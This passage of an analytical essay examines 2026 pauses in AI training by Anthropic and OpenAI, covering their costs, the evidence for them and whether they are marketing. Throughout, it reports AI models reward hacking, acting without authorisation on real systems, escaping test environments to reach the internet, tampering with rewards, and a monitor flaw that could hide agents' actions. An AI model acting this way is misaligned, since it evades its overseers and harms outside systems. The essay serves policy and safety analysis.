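Anthropic's steps were mostly smaller and less visible. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview. The model had begun to show signs of reward hacking, or earning rewards without doing the assigned task. For example, it padded its answers with disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a version from before the problem, changed the tasks and resumed training. It lost only days of training because it noticed the problem quickly. In an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it had not noticed similar behaviour until late in training.

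By spring Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. It also discovered that a fraction of its runs had accidentally rewarded the model's written reasoning, a mistake that can spoil the evidence in later models too (see the last section). In April it froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month and rebuilt the system behind them. It found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks and reinstated those only after fixing them.

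In the same period, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new product features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

The later pause followed two reports of Claude models acting without authorisation on real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic stopped outside security testing of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks, while it built a classifier that detects attempts to escape from a test and blocks them before they take effect. By August 31 it had restarted most of the training, but some tasks were still awaiting human review.

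### A second pause and a shelved model

Three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, one of its research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and using its most capable models internally. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying it resumed on October 1, 11 days later.

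OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws and misconfigurations that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), one flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, so the repair also benefited people outside OpenAI. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

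These results make it look as though the August pause ended too early, since the agents were still able to escape after weeks of work on security. In the earlier example with several rounds of testing, the developer should continue while another round finds enough to be worth its cost. A round that uncovers this much suggests that OpenAI should have run it in August. (It doesn't follow that the August work was useless, because without it the agents might have found more.)

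In late September OpenAI also halted the planned October rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

### A delay without an incident

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports him saying that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying he might extend the six-week delay if he isn't satisfied with the progress by January.

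Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and has set up restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal. It also says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic could have done much of that work without a delay, so not all 18,000 fixes can be counted as a benefit of the delay.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable ones, though safety research is exempt. This waiting period has a fixed length, while the other 2026 pauses lasted until the developer was satisfied. The fixed length makes it easier to check, but two weeks may pass without anyone learning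 enough to change the decision.

### Which rule the developers followed

Most of these decisions followed a fixed standard, under which the developer stops until it considers its safeguards good enough. OpenAI says it will slow or stop development whenever going ahead would pose an "unacceptable safety risk", and presents its August pause as an example. OpenAI may weigh costs and benefits when judging whether a risk is "unacceptable", but its statement doesn't explain how it decides.

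Only the August slowdown of Astra clearly followed a published capability threshold. The threshold determined when OpenAI acted, but the length of the delay depended on when OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The NRC's rule on adequate protection is similar in that it requires a change regardless of cost. GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to an explicit weighing of costs and benefits, at least as OpenAI describes it.

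A fixed standard is useful when a company is under pressure to release, because staff don't have to argue about the value of each extra week. But the right standard depends on how much the developer would learn by waiting. In the release example, the developer should accept up to a 25 percent chance of a bad model if it would learn nothing, but only about 3 percent if it would learn everything. A developer whose standard ignores this difference will sometimes hold a model too long and sometimes release one too early.

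Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy moves further from a fixed standard. It relies mainly on published safety plans and risk reports, and if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over competitors, the company no longer promises to pause.

That condition makes some sense. In the example based on Tan's model of a race, a developer should wait only if a rival is unlikely to release first, and a long lead makes a rival less likely to do so. The Mythos hold fits the condition well, because Anthropic believed it was several months ahead. The November delay fits less well, because Amodei says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. The policy allows a delay in a close race but doesn't require one.

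The condition is weakest when two developers are level, because neither has a significant lead. A rule of this kind would then let both continue, even if both would be better off stopping together. OpenAI's framework has its own clause about competitors, but the company didn't cite competitors as a reason for resuming in either of its two statements on Astra, made in August and September.

### What six weeks might cost

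Published revenue figures allow a rough estimate for the November delay. Reuters reported in August, citing a single source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Let R be that figure, s the fraction by which the new model would raise revenue, and D the delay in weeks. If the model reaches customers D weeks later than it otherwise would have, the lost revenue is

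R × s × D/52

If s is 20 percent, which is only a guess, six weeks cost $1.5 billion in revenue. The figure is about $0.4 billion if s is 5 percent and about $3.8 billion if it is 50 percent. The lost profit is smaller because Anthropic also avoids the expense of running the model for those six weeks. If that expense would take half of the revenue, the central estimate falls to $750 million.

The formula assumes that only one product is late. If every later model is also six weeks late, and revenue would otherwise double each year, Anthropic's revenue will always be about 7.7 percent lower than it would have been, or $5 billion a year lower at the July level. If the company instead makes up the lost time during training, the cost could be close to zero.

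Idle computers are a smaller cost of a pause than late products. Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips. If each chip costs $3 an hour, which is another assumption, leaving 100,000 idle for two weeks would waste about $100 million. OpenAI probably wasted less than that during its August pause because it continued smaller runs.

These are costs to the company. Society loses less than the company does if customers can buy something nearly as good from a rival, and more if the model is worth far more to customers than they pay, as with Dupuit's bridge. The estimate also leaves out any danger from letting a less careful rival move ahead.

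A break-even calculation shows roughly how much the delay must reduce risk to justify its cost. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's warning in September that, within six to 12 months, misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If the loss were $300 billion, a delay costing $1.5 billion would break even if it lowered the probability of that loss by half a percentage point, or 1 in 200.

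Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Suppose one extra year would cut the probability of the $300 billion loss from 10 to 5 percent, with each week contributing equally. A six-week delay would then lower the probability by almost 0.6 percentage points and barely pass the cost-benefit test. If a year would cut it only from 2 to 1 percent, the delay would fail by a wide margin, unless it also made larger disasters less likely. No published evidence shows which assumption is closer to the truth.

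### Why the benefits are harder to measure

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the pause, which makes OpenAI's tests of Astra hard to interpret. The company gave models extremely hard or impossible tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking nearby systems. In one set of tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. But the two models differ in many ways, and much of the work behind the improvement started well before the pause. The comparison suggests that Astra is safer than its predecessor, but not that two weeks without reinforcement learning caused the improvement.

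Anthropic's best evidence comes from an experiment in which its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed reward hacking. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own rewards. The model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

This supports the kind of cleaning that Anthropic did during its April freeze, but it probably exaggerates the effect, because all 80 tasks were faulty, while Anthropic found problems of any kind in just over a tenth of its normal tasks. It also doesn't show whether Anthropic had to freeze changes for a month to get the benefit or could have fixed the tasks gradually.

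Tests may fail to detect the harm that a pause is supposed to prevent. In a later analysis of its summer incidents, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviours it missed. A clean result after a pause could mean that the developer solved the problem or that its tests still fail to detect it.

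Most of the evidence also comes from the companies themselves. On August 19, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its training for several weeks over the preceding month. Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second of the leading developers to disclose a pause. The claim and the pause may be technically compatible, but the public heard the reassuring claim before it learned of the pause.

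Outside checks have been useful but incomplete. In a 2026 pilot review, METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal safeguards. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the repairs when they published their findings in October.

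### Whether the pauses are marketing

Critics say a simpler explanation for these announcements is that calling a product dangerous makes it sound powerful. *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this argument most fully. It traces such warnings from GPT-2, whose research team Amodei led, to the November delay, and points out that the 2026 warnings came close to a product launch or a financing event. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, after an offering raised $81 billion, and Amodei announced the delay 11 days later. The post admits that it can't prove anyone planned the timing.

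It also argues that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay. Outsiders didn't see the original November date, they won't see training start, and the company decides when its safeguards are ready. Anthropic kept selling new models in the meantime. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay calling for a slowdown, and new versions of Fable and Mythos came out ten days before the share listing.

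A related suspicion is that slowing down benefits a company that is already ahead. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* remarks that a general pause would be convenient for a developer with billions of dollars coming in. Amodei now wants a law that would make frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that a rich company can bear the costs of such a rule more easily than one trying to catch up. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto Romero mentions the view that Amodei's worries are marketing but assumes he is sincere, because his proposal has weaknesses either way.

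The strongest reply is that the dangers weren't invented. Hugging Face had detected the July break-in before OpenAI attributed it to its own agents. Some of the steps also seem like poor advertising. Anthropic didn't announce its February rollback or its April freeze until the end of August, when it was already explaining its failures, and OpenAI gave up a planned product when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Even the critic accepts that Anthropic probably did move its November date, because its October prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

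The critic's argument from the share price is weaker. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, and the critic concludes that investors didn't see six weeks as a cost. But a loss of $1.5 billion is only about 0.1 percent of a company worth $1.3 trillion. Even if all its future profits arrived six weeks late, its value would fall by only about 1 percent at a discount rate of 10 percent. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day, as the critic acknowledges, so a cost of that size could easily be too small to detect in the day's price movements.

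Both explanations can be true. A company can protect people and its reputation at once, and a break-in by its own agents is bad for business. The total test depends on what a pause achieves, so a pause made for publicity can still pass. Motive matters more for predicting what the company will do when safety brings no commercial advantage. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

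A public delay is weak evidence about motive because sincere and cynical developers would both be likely to announce one. Suppose we think a developer is equally likely to be sincere or cynical. If a sincere developer would announce a delay 80 percent of the time and a cynical one 60 percent, the announcement raises the chance that the developer is sincere from 50 to only 57 percent. If a sincere developer would make a burdensome change without publicizing it 50 percent of the time and a cynical one 10 percent, discovering such a change raises the chance from 50 to 83 percent. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why the April freeze is stronger evidence than the November essay, although we know of the freeze only from Anthropic.

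Developers could make their delays easier to believe. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but Mowshowitz thinks neither has fully kept that promise, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A narrower arrangement might be enough for a pause. A developer could give an evaluator its planned start date and criteria for resuming before it announces anything, then let the evaluator publish whether the developer kept to them.
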